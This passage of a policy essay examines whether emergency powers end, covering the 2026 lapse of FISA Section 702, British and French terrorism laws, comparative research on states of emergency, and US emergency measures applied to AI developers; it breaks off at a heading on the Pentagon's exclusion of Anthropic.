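The warrant dispute returned in 2026. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) reports that in April the House rejected an 18-month renewal without changes and a five-year renewal with some. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed a compromise called the SAFE Act. Durbin told Congress that the bill would renew Section 702 for three years but require a warrant before officials could read Americans' messages.

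Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that the government should not read an American's emails without convincing a judge, however it obtained them. Opponents reply that the government collected the messages lawfully, and that agents often search for Americans who may be victims of a foreign plot, when there would be no evidence of wrongdoing to show a judge. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that such searches generally need a warrant, but the ruling does not bind other courts.

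By early June, Congress seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reports that a House vote to extend the law failed on June 11. The law lapsed at the end of the next day. Trump also made agreement harder by saying he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to a bill on proof of citizenship for voters, according to Fox News' *SEE IT* (2026).

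As in 2020, the law lapsed because of distrust of the people who would use it and a dispute over safeguards. Few who voted against renewal argued that the foreign threat had ended.

### Why collection continued

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how surveillance could outlast the law that had authorized it:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect.
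2. The surveillance court reviews these procedures and can approve surveillance under them for up to a year.
3. The government sends directives to communications companies, which must then hand over their customers' messages when an agency selects a target.
4. If the law expires, a transition clause keeps every order, authorization and directive in effect until its own expiry date.
5. The court can still enforce the directives, and companies that obey keep their protection from lawsuits.

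Because the court approves procedures rather than individual names, agencies can apparently go on adding targets after the lapse. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo tested an earlier version of the transition clause in 2008. It was fighting a directive when the temporary law of 2007 expired, but the court ruled that the directive was still binding. Congress later strengthened the clause, as the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) points out.

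The current certification runs until March 2027, as Durbin told Congress in April when he argued that no emergency excused a rushed renewal. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant rule, gives the approval date as March 17, 2026, so a one-year certification would end around March 17, 2027. The order is still secret. In a July hearing transcript that the Department of Justice (2026) released, Senator Chris Coons said the court had approved the program in March but found compliance problems. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, did not dispute this or promise to release the opinion.

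Once the certification ends, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not realistically do this for close to 350,000 people, so expiry in March would sharply reduce this kind of collection.

### The case for renewal

Supporters of Section 702 say the threats it addresses have not passed. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in March that agencies use it every day to stop terrorist attacks, catch fentanyl traffickers and identify foreign spies. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program. In a June statement, the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quoted Trump crediting the program with military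 success in Venezuela and Iran, and the country's top general warning that losing it would put troops at greater risk.

Supporters also argue that the transition clause is an unreliable substitute for a law. Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, told News From The States that it was "a dangerous assumption" to expect the program to work seamlessly after expiry. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, did not consider the lapse a horrific risk but thought it irresponsible, because Congress could have avoided any risk by passing an extension.

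The program's share of the daily briefing is decent evidence that it produces a lot of intelligence, although it does not show how much the government could have obtained otherwise. The variety of threats is a reason to doubt that Section 702 is still a temporary response to September 11, because terrorism, drugs, espionage and wars with foreign states will not all end on a recognizable date. Supporters are in effect asking for a standing intelligence power, which may be sensible but is different from what Bush authorized in October 2001.

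Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the recent reforms have worked. Himes wrote that Congress had made 56 reforms in 2024 and that there had since been "zero evidence of intentional abuse". In June, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has long criticized the program, told colleagues that searches in the category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. He said the FBI had refused to explain why. The increase does not prove abuse, but Congress can't rule abuse out while the explanation and the court's March opinion are secret.

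### Where the dispute stood in early December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, which gave supporters of renewal a reason to hurry, since the new members take their seats in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the existing Congress to act because he expected "a very different 702" in 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Privacy advocates said this push ignored the election result (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

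The attorney general and the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence wrote to Congress in November, asking it to renew Section 702. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the defense bill without a proper debate and vote. They wanted a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' personal data from commercial brokers. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense bill, and the law was still lapsed on December 4.

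### Two readings of the lapse

Campaigners treated the lapse as proof that a sunset clause can work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated it the same day in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). The government can no longer ask the court for a new yearly certification, and supporters of the power must now pass a law to restore it. Without a sunset clause, critics would have had to pass a repeal and probably override a veto. The lapse also improved the critics' bargaining position, which is why Himes wanted a vote before January.

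The lapse can also be read as showing that a power can outlast the law that authorized it. Agencies can keep collecting under an existing certification for about nine months after Congress let their authority expire, and companies must keep helping them. Some officials may not accept the end of the certification either. Six days before the lapse, Cotton and Grassley, the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees, asked the administration to draft a lawful executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would make the program depend on the president's decision alone instead of a law that Congress debates.

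For now the second reading fits the facts better, because legal authority has receded but its use has not. Congress itself allowed the nine months of extra collection, however, when it wrote the transition clause. The clause also removes a common argument for hasty renewal, that collection would otherwise stop overnight. In April 2024, according to Demand Progress, the Justice Department acknowledged that a new certification would ordinarily let it compel companies to cooperate into 2025. Members of Congress who know this can hold out for reforms.

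If Congress restores Section 702 before the certification expires, the surveillance will have continued throughout the lapse in the law. If Congress does not, the spring of 2027 will be the first real test of whether the program ends when Congress declines to renew it.

### The force authorizations, Guantanamo and the 2001 emergency

Congress set no end date for the authorization of force that President Bush signed on September 18, 2001. The authorization covers those who planned or aided the attacks and those who harbored them, but presidents have extended it to groups and countries that had no part in the attacks. In 2014 President Obama applied it to the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. The authorization is still in force, although American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021.

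A separate 2002 authorization covered the war in Iraq. In 2020 the first Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad. Congress repealed it in the defense law of December 2025, more than 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell. By then presidents could find other legal grounds for most of what they wanted to do in the region, so the repeal did little to limit them.

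The 2001 authorization is also the main legal basis for holding terrorism suspects without trial at Guantanamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba. The military has held about 780 men there since January 2002, and by January 2025 only 15 remained. Most of the others had left under agreements with foreign governments. When Obama took office in 2009, he ordered the prison closed within a year, but Congress barred him from moving the prisoners to the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration began holding migrants at the base, some of them in a building that had housed terrorism suspects. The government had also held migrants there in the 1990s.

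Bush also declared a national emergency on September 14, 2001, a month after declaring a separate one over export controls. The September declaration let him call up reservists and keep officers in service beyond their normal terms. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing it.

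## Temporary terrorism laws in Britain and France

Britain and France ended their temporary terrorism powers, but only after their parliaments had written much of the content into permanent law. The United States has not ended its comparable emergency of 2001.

### Northern Ireland's special powers

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act in 1922, during a wave of violence involving the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The act granted wartime-style powers, and from June of that year ministers could intern suspects without trial. They interned 732 people by 1924, according to the encyclopedia entry *Special Powers Act*, which partly attributes the fall in violence from late 1922 to the law. The outbreak of civil war south of the border also contributed to the fall.

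Parliament kept the law after the violence fell, renewing it every year until 1928 and then for five years before making it permanent, as a minister explained in Hansard (1972). Ministers used internment again in 1938–46, 1956–61 and 1971–73, when the IRA had resumed its campaigns, so they were at least using the power against the threat it was meant for. In 1973 the British Parliament, which had taken over the government of Northern Ireland, replaced the act with another emergency law, under which judges tried many terrorism cases without a jury.

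### A quarter of a century of temporary law

In July 1974 an MP asked the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, whether he wanted powers as strong as those Parliament had granted against an IRA bombing campaign in 1939. Jenkins replied that extra powers would not be helpful at the time, according to Hansard. On November 21, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Four days later Jenkins announced new powers, which he called "Draconian", and promised to review them within six months. The House of Commons passed the bill in a single sitting, and it became law on November 29.

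The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act banned the IRA in Great Britain. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let the home secretary exclude people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. It would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

In April 1975 Jenkins told MPs that letting the act lapse would be unwise, but that he did not intend to keep it longer than necessary, and he extended it for six months. In November he asked Parliament "with regret" for a second temporary act. Tushnet's account fits this case less well than it fits the American secrecy laws, because Jenkins had turned down new powers four months before he asked for them.

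Parliament kept renewing the powers until the end of the century. Ministers had to ask for renewal every year, but the powers still grew. The journalist Paul Anderson, in *Taking Liberties*, lists expansions in 1976, 1984, 1989 and 1996.

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended the conflict that had justified these acts. Parliament then passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no expiry date. An official inquiry had concluded in 1996 that the threat from international groups meant Britain would need permanent terrorism laws even if Northern Ireland had a lasting peace. Irish violence had not stopped completely either, and a splinter group killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998.

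Some of the old powers disappeared. Parliament repealed internment in 1998, and the new act left out exclusion orders. But the act defined terrorism more broadly, to include serious damage to property and acts in support of causes anywhere in the world.

Britain strengthened oversight of detention before charge, then extended how long it could last. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had broken the law by holding a suspect for four days and six hours without taking him to a judge. The government kept its seven-day limit by formally opting out of the requirement. The 2000 act transferred the power to approve detention beyond 48 hours from a minister to a judge. Parliament then raised the limit to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 in 2006. The 28-day limit needed yearly renewal, and in January 2011 a new government let it lapse, returning the maximum to 14 days.

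### Detention without trial after 2001

In December 2001 Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if the government could not deport them, often because they might face torture at home. To do this, Britain declared a public emergency and opted out of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nine detainees challenged the law. Most had been in custody for almost three years when the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case on December 16, 2004, according to the Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*.

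In *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the judges ruled against the government by eight to one. They found the power disproportionate and discriminatory, because it applied only to foreigners although some British citizens posed a similar threat. Most of them accepted the government's view that there was an emergency, but Lord Hoffmann did not. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

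The ruling did not free the men, because British courts can declare that an act breaches human rights but cannot strike it down. 4NI's *Foreign detainees win human rights appeal in Lords* (2004) reported that Charles Clarke, on his first day as home secretary, said they would stay in prison while he reviewed the law. Parliament replaced the power in March 2005 and replaced its successor in 2011.

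| Period | What the home secretary could do | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Imprison suspects indefinitely without trial | Foreigners the government could not deport |
| 2005–2011 | Issue control orders, with long curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors and phones | Foreigners and British citizens |
| Since 2011 | Issue milder notices, known as TPIMs, with overnight curfews and a maximum length | Foreigners and British citizens |

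Each replacement was milder than the law it replaced, but the 2005 act extended the restrictions to British citizens, which dealt with the complaint about discrimination. Parliament later reversed some of the 2011 concessions. In 2015 it let the home secretary move suspects to another town again, and in 2021 it raised the maximum length of a notice from two years to five.

Ministers now rarely use the power, but it remains in law. The security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), told Parliament in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* that two TPIM notices were in force on November 30, 2025, both on British citizens. The power expires every five years unless Parliament extends it, which it did in 2016 and 2021. It is next due to expire at the end of December 13, 2026, and the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists a draft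 order to continue it. In 2023 Parliament created similar measures for people suspected of working for hostile states. Jarvis (2026) reported in *State Threat Prevention and Investigation* that ministers had not used them on anyone by April 2026.

### The French state of emergency

A law passed in April 1955, during the Algerian war, allows the French government to declare a state of emergency. The government declared one on the night of November 13, 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Prefects, who represent the state locally, could then order home searches without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could put people under house arrest.

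In the first weeks of the emergency, French authorities carried out an average of 87 searches and ordered 12 house arrests a day, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. By the end, they had carried out roughly 4,500 searches and issued about 750 house arrest orders.

Use of the powers fell long before the emergency ended. Figures from the Sénat (2016), the upper house, show 268 people under house arrest on February 25, 2016. The ministry then re-examined the cases, and by May 1 only 69 orders were in force. On June 30, 2017, 62 people were under house arrest, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l’état d’urgence* (2017). Searches seldom uncovered terrorism. The Sénat's *Bilan de l’État d’urgence* lists 590 searches from July 22, 2016 on, which led to 65 legal cases, 25 of them for terrorist offenses.

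The French Parliament extended the emergency six times. On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande announced that it would end that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

On June 22, 2017, the government of Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, presented two bills to parliament. One extended the emergency for the last time, and the other prepared its replacement. Parliament passed the replacement that October, with four powers modeled on those of the emergency:

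- setting up security zones around events, with searches of people who enter
- closing places of worship
- imposing control measures, which confine people to an area and make them report to the police
- searching homes.

The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, after 719 days, when the new law took effect. Parliament had set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, but it extended them to July 2021 and then removed the expiry date. A supporter of the 2021 bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that it merely confirmed "experimental" measures and was not a turning point.

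### Ending an emergency on paper

The French government ended the state of emergency because it expected the threat to last. In its report to parliament, *Mise en œuvre de la loi n° 2017-1510 du 30 octobre 2017* (2018), it explained that the emergency could not go on as long as the threat would, so France needed ordinary laws that would be just as effective.

A count of declared emergencies would therefore show that France's emergency powers had ended in November 2017, although the interior minister could still confine a suspect to one town without a trial. Gross had described years earlier how exceptional powers move into ordinary law. This suits a government because ministers can take credit for ending the emergency while officials keep the powers they value. Opponents lose the vote that came with each renewal.

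Permanent laws can have advantages, though. The French parliament debated the 2017 law over several months, whereas the British parliament passed the 1974 act within days of an atrocity. Ministers in both countries also argue that the permanent powers are narrower than the temporary ones and have better safeguards.

### Control measures in France

On paper, the control measures are clearly milder than house arrest under the emergency.

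| | House arrest, 2015–2017 | Control measure, since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing any threat to security and public order | Preventing terrorism |
| Confinement | At home for up to 12 hours a day | Within an area at least as large as the person's town |
| Reporting to the police | Up to three times a day | At most once a day |

The difference in purpose matters because the government had used house arrest against climate activists during the 2015 Paris climate summit. In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 25 septembre 2017* (2017), the government reasonably argued that it could now be more selective, since in November 2015 officials had known little about the danger and had needed to act fast and forcefully.

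In the new law's first year, the interior minister imposed 73 control measures. The number rose to an average of about 140 new measures a year over the next four years, not counting renewals. It rose sharply again before the 2024 Olympics, according to Hennette-Vauchez, Klausser and Louis (2026), whose study of 240 court decisions on the measures covers the period before that increase.

Lower-court judges rejected 181 of the 197 challenges. That is weak evidence of lax supervision, because ministry lawyers screen the cases first and people challenged only about one measure in six. The reasons judges accepted are more worrying. In 2020 a court near Paris upheld a measure against a man by citing his record of violence, theft, drug offenses and escape from custody, none of it related to terrorism. In another case, the same court held that the ministry could rely on allegations even though a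 criminal court had acquitted the man of them.

The purpose of the measures has also changed. When parliament debated the 2017 law, the deputy Didier Paris described them as a way to resolve doubts about people who might prove dangerous. But 87 of the 121 people who went to court had been released from prison, and 53 of those had served sentences for terrorist offenses. Hennette-Vauchez and colleagues conclude that the measures now act as an extension of prison sentences. Watching convicted terrorists after their release is easier to defend than confining people who have never been tried, but it differs from the purpose Paris described.

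Higher courts have set some limits. In 2021 the Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws, rejected a plan to let the measures last two years for some people leaving prison, so the 12-month maximum stayed in place.

The government's case is stronger for home searches, which now need a judge's approval. In the first year prefects made 86 requests, the judge refused 13, and police carried out 69 searches, compared with thousands during the emergency.

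### Banned organizations in Britain

Britain's power to ban organizations has better safeguards than it had in 1974, but it is also much broader. The 1974 act covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland, and ministers used it and its successors to ban two groups in Great Britain. Under the 2000 act, the home secretary can ban any group involved in terrorism, whatever its cause, and more than 80 are now banned. Parliament must approve each ban, and the group can appeal to a special tribunal. An independent reviewer also reports on how the terrorism laws work, but cannot stop ministers from using them.

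On July 5, 2025, the British government banned Palestine Action, a protest group that had damaged arms factories and military aircraft. Members of Parliament could not vote on the ban separately, because ministers had put it in the same order as bans on two violent far-right groups. Supporting a banned group is a crime, and the police arrested many people for holding signs. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) gives 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain that year, compared with 250 the year before. Of these, 2,779 were linked to support for Palestine Action.

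Palestine Action's methods included serious damage to property, so the ban was not an obvious misreading of the Terrorism Act 2000. The problem lies partly in the act's definition of terrorism, which Parliament wrote when it replaced the temporary laws. After an appeal ruling on the ban, the legal commentator David Allen Green argued in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that an already broad law now came with broad ministerial powers too.

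## What makes emergency powers end

We can't work out how often emergency powers do lasting damage from Britain and France alone, or even from a long list of cases, so political scientists have compared states of emergency across many countries. In this research, a state of emergency is a formal declaration that gives the executive extra powers and often lets it suspend some rights.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

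In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings of political systems that the V-Dem institute collects from more than 3,000 experts, and found 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. They matched the ratings with data on declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Where a substantial decline coincided with a state of emergency, 86 percent of the democracies collapsed.

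The 59 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise it to about 3.2 percent, and most democracies that declared one would still not erode that year. The estimate is also imprecise. A revised edition of *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) puts the increase at 75 percent.

The title of the first edition compares a state of emergency to a fever, which can be both a symptom of illness and a danger in itself. A leader who already wants to weaken democracy has good reason to declare an emergency. A coup attempt or an insurgency can also both damage a democracy and prompt a declaration. In either case, democratic erosion would accompany emergencies even if the declarations did no harm.

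*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) compares emergencies by cause, using data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Democratic institutions got worse when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest. They did not change after declarations over terrorism, and most of them improved after declarations over natural disasters. These differences should be smaller if the declaration itself caused most of the damage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because governments may take harsher powers against protesters than after a flood, and the sample includes dictatorships, which have more room to improve.

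The result for terrorism is the most relevant to security powers, but other evidence is less reassuring. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* that, across 79 countries, declaring an emergency generally led to substantially more government repression. Both findings could be true, since a government can repress suspects heavily while elections and parliament continue as before.

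### Five democracies that declined

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* looks more closely at five countries that had been democracies for at least 15 years before they declined: South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. It summarizes a longer study, *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, by Dagan and Benvenisty (2026).

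Turkey's democracy had been declining for years before the failed coup of 2016, as President Erdoğan's government tightened its control over the courts and the media. The emergency that followed made the decline much faster. The government purged the civil service, the courts and the universities, and changed the constitution while political activity was restricted. The emergency ended in 2018, but by then the amended constitution gave the president wide powers to rule by decree.

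Hungary's government rewrote the constitution's emergency rules early on. From 2015 it governed under overlapping emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often used its emergency powers for unrelated purposes.

South Korea is the most hopeful case. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted and some security forces hesitated. Within hours, legislators reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon later lost office.

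The Israeli researchers chose countries where democracy had already declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. They acknowledge that many democracies have survived emergencies. Their cases are better evidence of what happens when a government that is already dismantling democracy gets emergency powers.

### How constitutions affect what governments do

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *State of Emergency* that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency rules, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. They examine how these rules affect governments' incentives, including how much power a declaration gives the executive.

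The chapter *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* measures how quickly countries regained their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, while others took a long time or may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

This finding does not support the claim that emergency powers always persist or the claim that they recede automatically. But the study measures general conditions rather than particular powers. A country can regain its old civil liberties score while a new detention law remains in force, so the finding is better evidence of how governments use their powers than of what the law allows.

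The incentives also seem to affect whether a government declares an emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the main predictor of a declaration during the first wave of COVID-19 was the power the government stood to gain. The severity of the epidemic made no difference. Some governments issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency.

### The pandemic as a test

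COVID-19 is the largest recent test of whether governments give emergency powers back. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. But these emergencies gave governments health powers, such as the power to close schools and keep people at home, which are easier to end than most security powers. Almost everybody felt the restrictions, and governments published infection figures that anyone could check. The end of lockdowns is therefore weak evidence about whether governments give up secret surveillance.

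The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies in *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020). More than 90 percent of the countries included a sunset clause that usually took effect after 15 days to three months, but almost all of them had extended their orders by June 2020. New Zealand had renewed its seven-day order at least seven times, and Spain was renewing its order every 15 days.

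The renewals eventually stopped in these countries, but at very different times. Estonia's state of emergency lasted 65 days. France's emergency regime lasted 861 days in one form or another, Romania's 718 and Hungary's 673. All four had ended by the end of 2022, although Hungary by then had another emergency in force over the war in Ukraine. The American national emergency ended in April 2023, after more than three years.

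Some measures became permanent. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, but Parliament kept some practical changes, such as wider use of video links in court. Belgium passed a standing pandemic law that took effect in October 2021 and lets future governments restrict daily life. However, a parliament that writes such rules in advance can also add safeguards that a rushed decree would lack.

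The pandemic's broader effect on democracy was smaller than many scholars had feared. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that the pandemic caused no further democratic decline worldwide in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021, though it worsened existing weaknesses in some countries. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that courts and legislatures in democracies were generally providing formal oversight.

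In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful states of emergency during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the constitution's emergency rules were more permissive and, surprisingly, where the rule of law was stronger. In earlier work, Bjørnskov and Voigt counted an emergency as unconstitutional if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers or kept it in place past the maximum term.

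### Sunset clauses and periodic votes

The pandemic suggests that sunset clauses and periodic votes do little to shorten an emergency while most legislators still want the power. They matter more once support has weakened, as when Congress let Section 702 lapse in 2026.

Renewal can easily become routine. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament, the Knesset, can extend it by a simple majority for up to a year at a time. Johnson explains that the Knesset keeps extending it partly because some government directives are valid only during an emergency. Ending the emergency would cancel those directives, which the government wants to keep, unless the Knesset first gave them a different legal basis.

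Legislators can also avoid deciding on renewal separately by attaching it to a bill they have to pass, as Congress did with the Defense Production Act. Or they can move the power into ordinary law, as France did in 2017. A government may not need to pass a new law with a sunset clause. Nepal, for example, relied on a 57-year-old infectious disease act during the pandemic. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy found sunset clauses in 52 percent of the countries it tracked then, not all of which were democracies.

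A stricter alternative is a limit that nobody can extend. The Roman Republic gave its dictators six months, and none of the roughly ninety men who held the office over three centuries broke the rule. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of 60. But the danger may last longer than the law allows, which tempts a government to act illegally.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

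In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed requiring increasingly large legislative majorities to renew emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month renewal would need 60 percent, the one after that 70, and every later renewal 80.

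The table applies this to a chamber of 100 members in which everyone votes and the first approval lasts two months. The last column assumes that the governing party has 55 seats and votes as a bloc.

| Time of vote | Votes needed to continue | Opponents needed to end it | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the declaration | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| After 2 months | 60 | 41 | 5 |
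| After 4 months | 70 | 31 | 15 |
| After 6 months, then every 2 months | 80 | 21 | 25 |

After six months, the government would need the votes of more than half of the opposition's 45 members to extend the emergency. It would end even if members voted 79 to 21 to extend it. An American president needs only 34 senators to keep an emergency in force.

The government could not reset the required majority by letting the emergency expire and declaring a new one the next day, because the requirement would fall only as gradually as it had risen. Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Otherwise a government that needed opposition votes would have a strong reason to hide its mistakes.

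Ackerman expects the rising threshold to affect behavior well before the last vote. A president who will soon need opposition support has reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who worry about civil liberties can support the emergency at first, when voters are frightened, and oppose it later without looking weak on terrorism.

A small minority might end a power that the country still needs, or demand unrelated favors for its votes. Ackerman accepts some of this risk because he thinks a legislature would still produce an overwhelming majority if the danger were grave enough. He designed the system for occasional terrorist attacks and doubts that any legal structure could protect civil liberties if attacks were too frequent.

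A government can also avoid the system by using other laws. South Africa's constitution already has a simpler version, in which later extensions of a state of emergency need 60 percent of the National Assembly. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, and a minister kept extending it for about two years. A legislature could also write the powers into permanent law, as France did. The party with 55 seats could not renew the emergency alone after two months, but it could still pass an ordinary statute. Ackerman's rule would therefore have to cover laws that recreate emergency powers under another name.

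### Courts and independent reviewers

Courts can end a power even when the government and legislature want to keep it. During the pandemic, the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin struck down emergency orders, according to *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) found that people could challenge health measures in court in all but six of the 48 countries and territories it covered, and most of those six were not stable democracies.

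But a right to sue doesn't mean that judges will rule in time. Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges allow a great deal during a crisis and regret it afterwards, as happened after the Korematsu ruling. This works tolerably well if crises are rare and end. In a long crisis, the permissive rulings become precedents before judges come to regret them. A government can also restrict the courts, as India's did in the 1970s when it amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations. India later reversed the change.

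Independent reviewers can examine whether a power works, a question courts seldom ask. The American privacy board did this with the bulk phone records program. However, reviewers usually can only advise, and governments can weaken them. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few to open new investigations. Houlihan and Underwood found that legislative inquiries took a long time and often began only after the emergency was over.

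### Conditions for ending written in advance

A declaration can also state what would end it. Brazil tied its pandemic emergency to the World Health Organization's, according to Lex-Atlas. This lets an outside body, rather than the officials who hold the power, decide when the danger has passed, but that body may move too slowly for a particular country. The WHO did not end its emergency until May 2023, long after most democracies had lifted their main restrictions.

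Such a condition is harder to write for a security threat, because no body like the WHO declares that terrorism or espionage is over. If the government decides whether the condition has been met, the safeguard can fail completely, as it did with Britain's wartime identity card.

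## Emergency measures already used on AI

The American government has used emergency and national security powers on AI several times since 2023, and it has already dropped two of the measures. The table lists the main measures and two arrangements that the government describes as voluntary. Only the power plant orders came with an end date.

| Measure | Legal basis | End date at the start | What became of it |
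|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for AI developers, October 2023 | Defense Production Act | None | Ended in January 2025 |
| Orders keeping power plants open, from May 2025 | Federal Power Act | 90 days, renewable | Renewed repeatedly |
| Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains, March 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | None announced | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |
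| License requirement for two Anthropic models, June 12, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | None announced | Lifted on June 30 |
| Government review of models before release, June 2026 | Executive order, voluntary | None | Detailed rules still secret in mid-October |
| Safety accord with six companies, September 2026 | None, voluntary | None | First deadlines fall on December 31 |

### The reporting duty of 2023

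In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act's power to demand information from businesses. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but never finalized it.

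President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order's reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

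The reporting duty ended because a new president thought it held back American companies, even though the AI race with China was as intense as before. It was easy to end because one president had created it by executive order and the next could cancel it the same way. The Defense Production Act still allowed the president to demand such reports.

### Emergency orders for power plants

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during a war or an electricity shortage. If the order conflicts with environmental rules, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. In May 2025 the Energy Department used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, eight days before its owner planned to close it. The department renewed the order in August and November and issued similar orders for other plants.

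AI is at most an indirect reason for these orders, because their legal ground is a shortage of generating capacity. But in April 2025 Trump had told the department to speed up such orders, and he blamed the surge in electricity demand partly on AI data centers.

Tushnet's account fits this case well. In 2017 Trump's first administration proposed special payments to keep coal and nuclear plants in business, but federal regulators rejected the plan. Officials were therefore trying to save coal plants years before they could cite data centers' demand for power as a reason. That demand is real, but officials could use it to justify renewing the orders for as long as the AI industry keeps growing.

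### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

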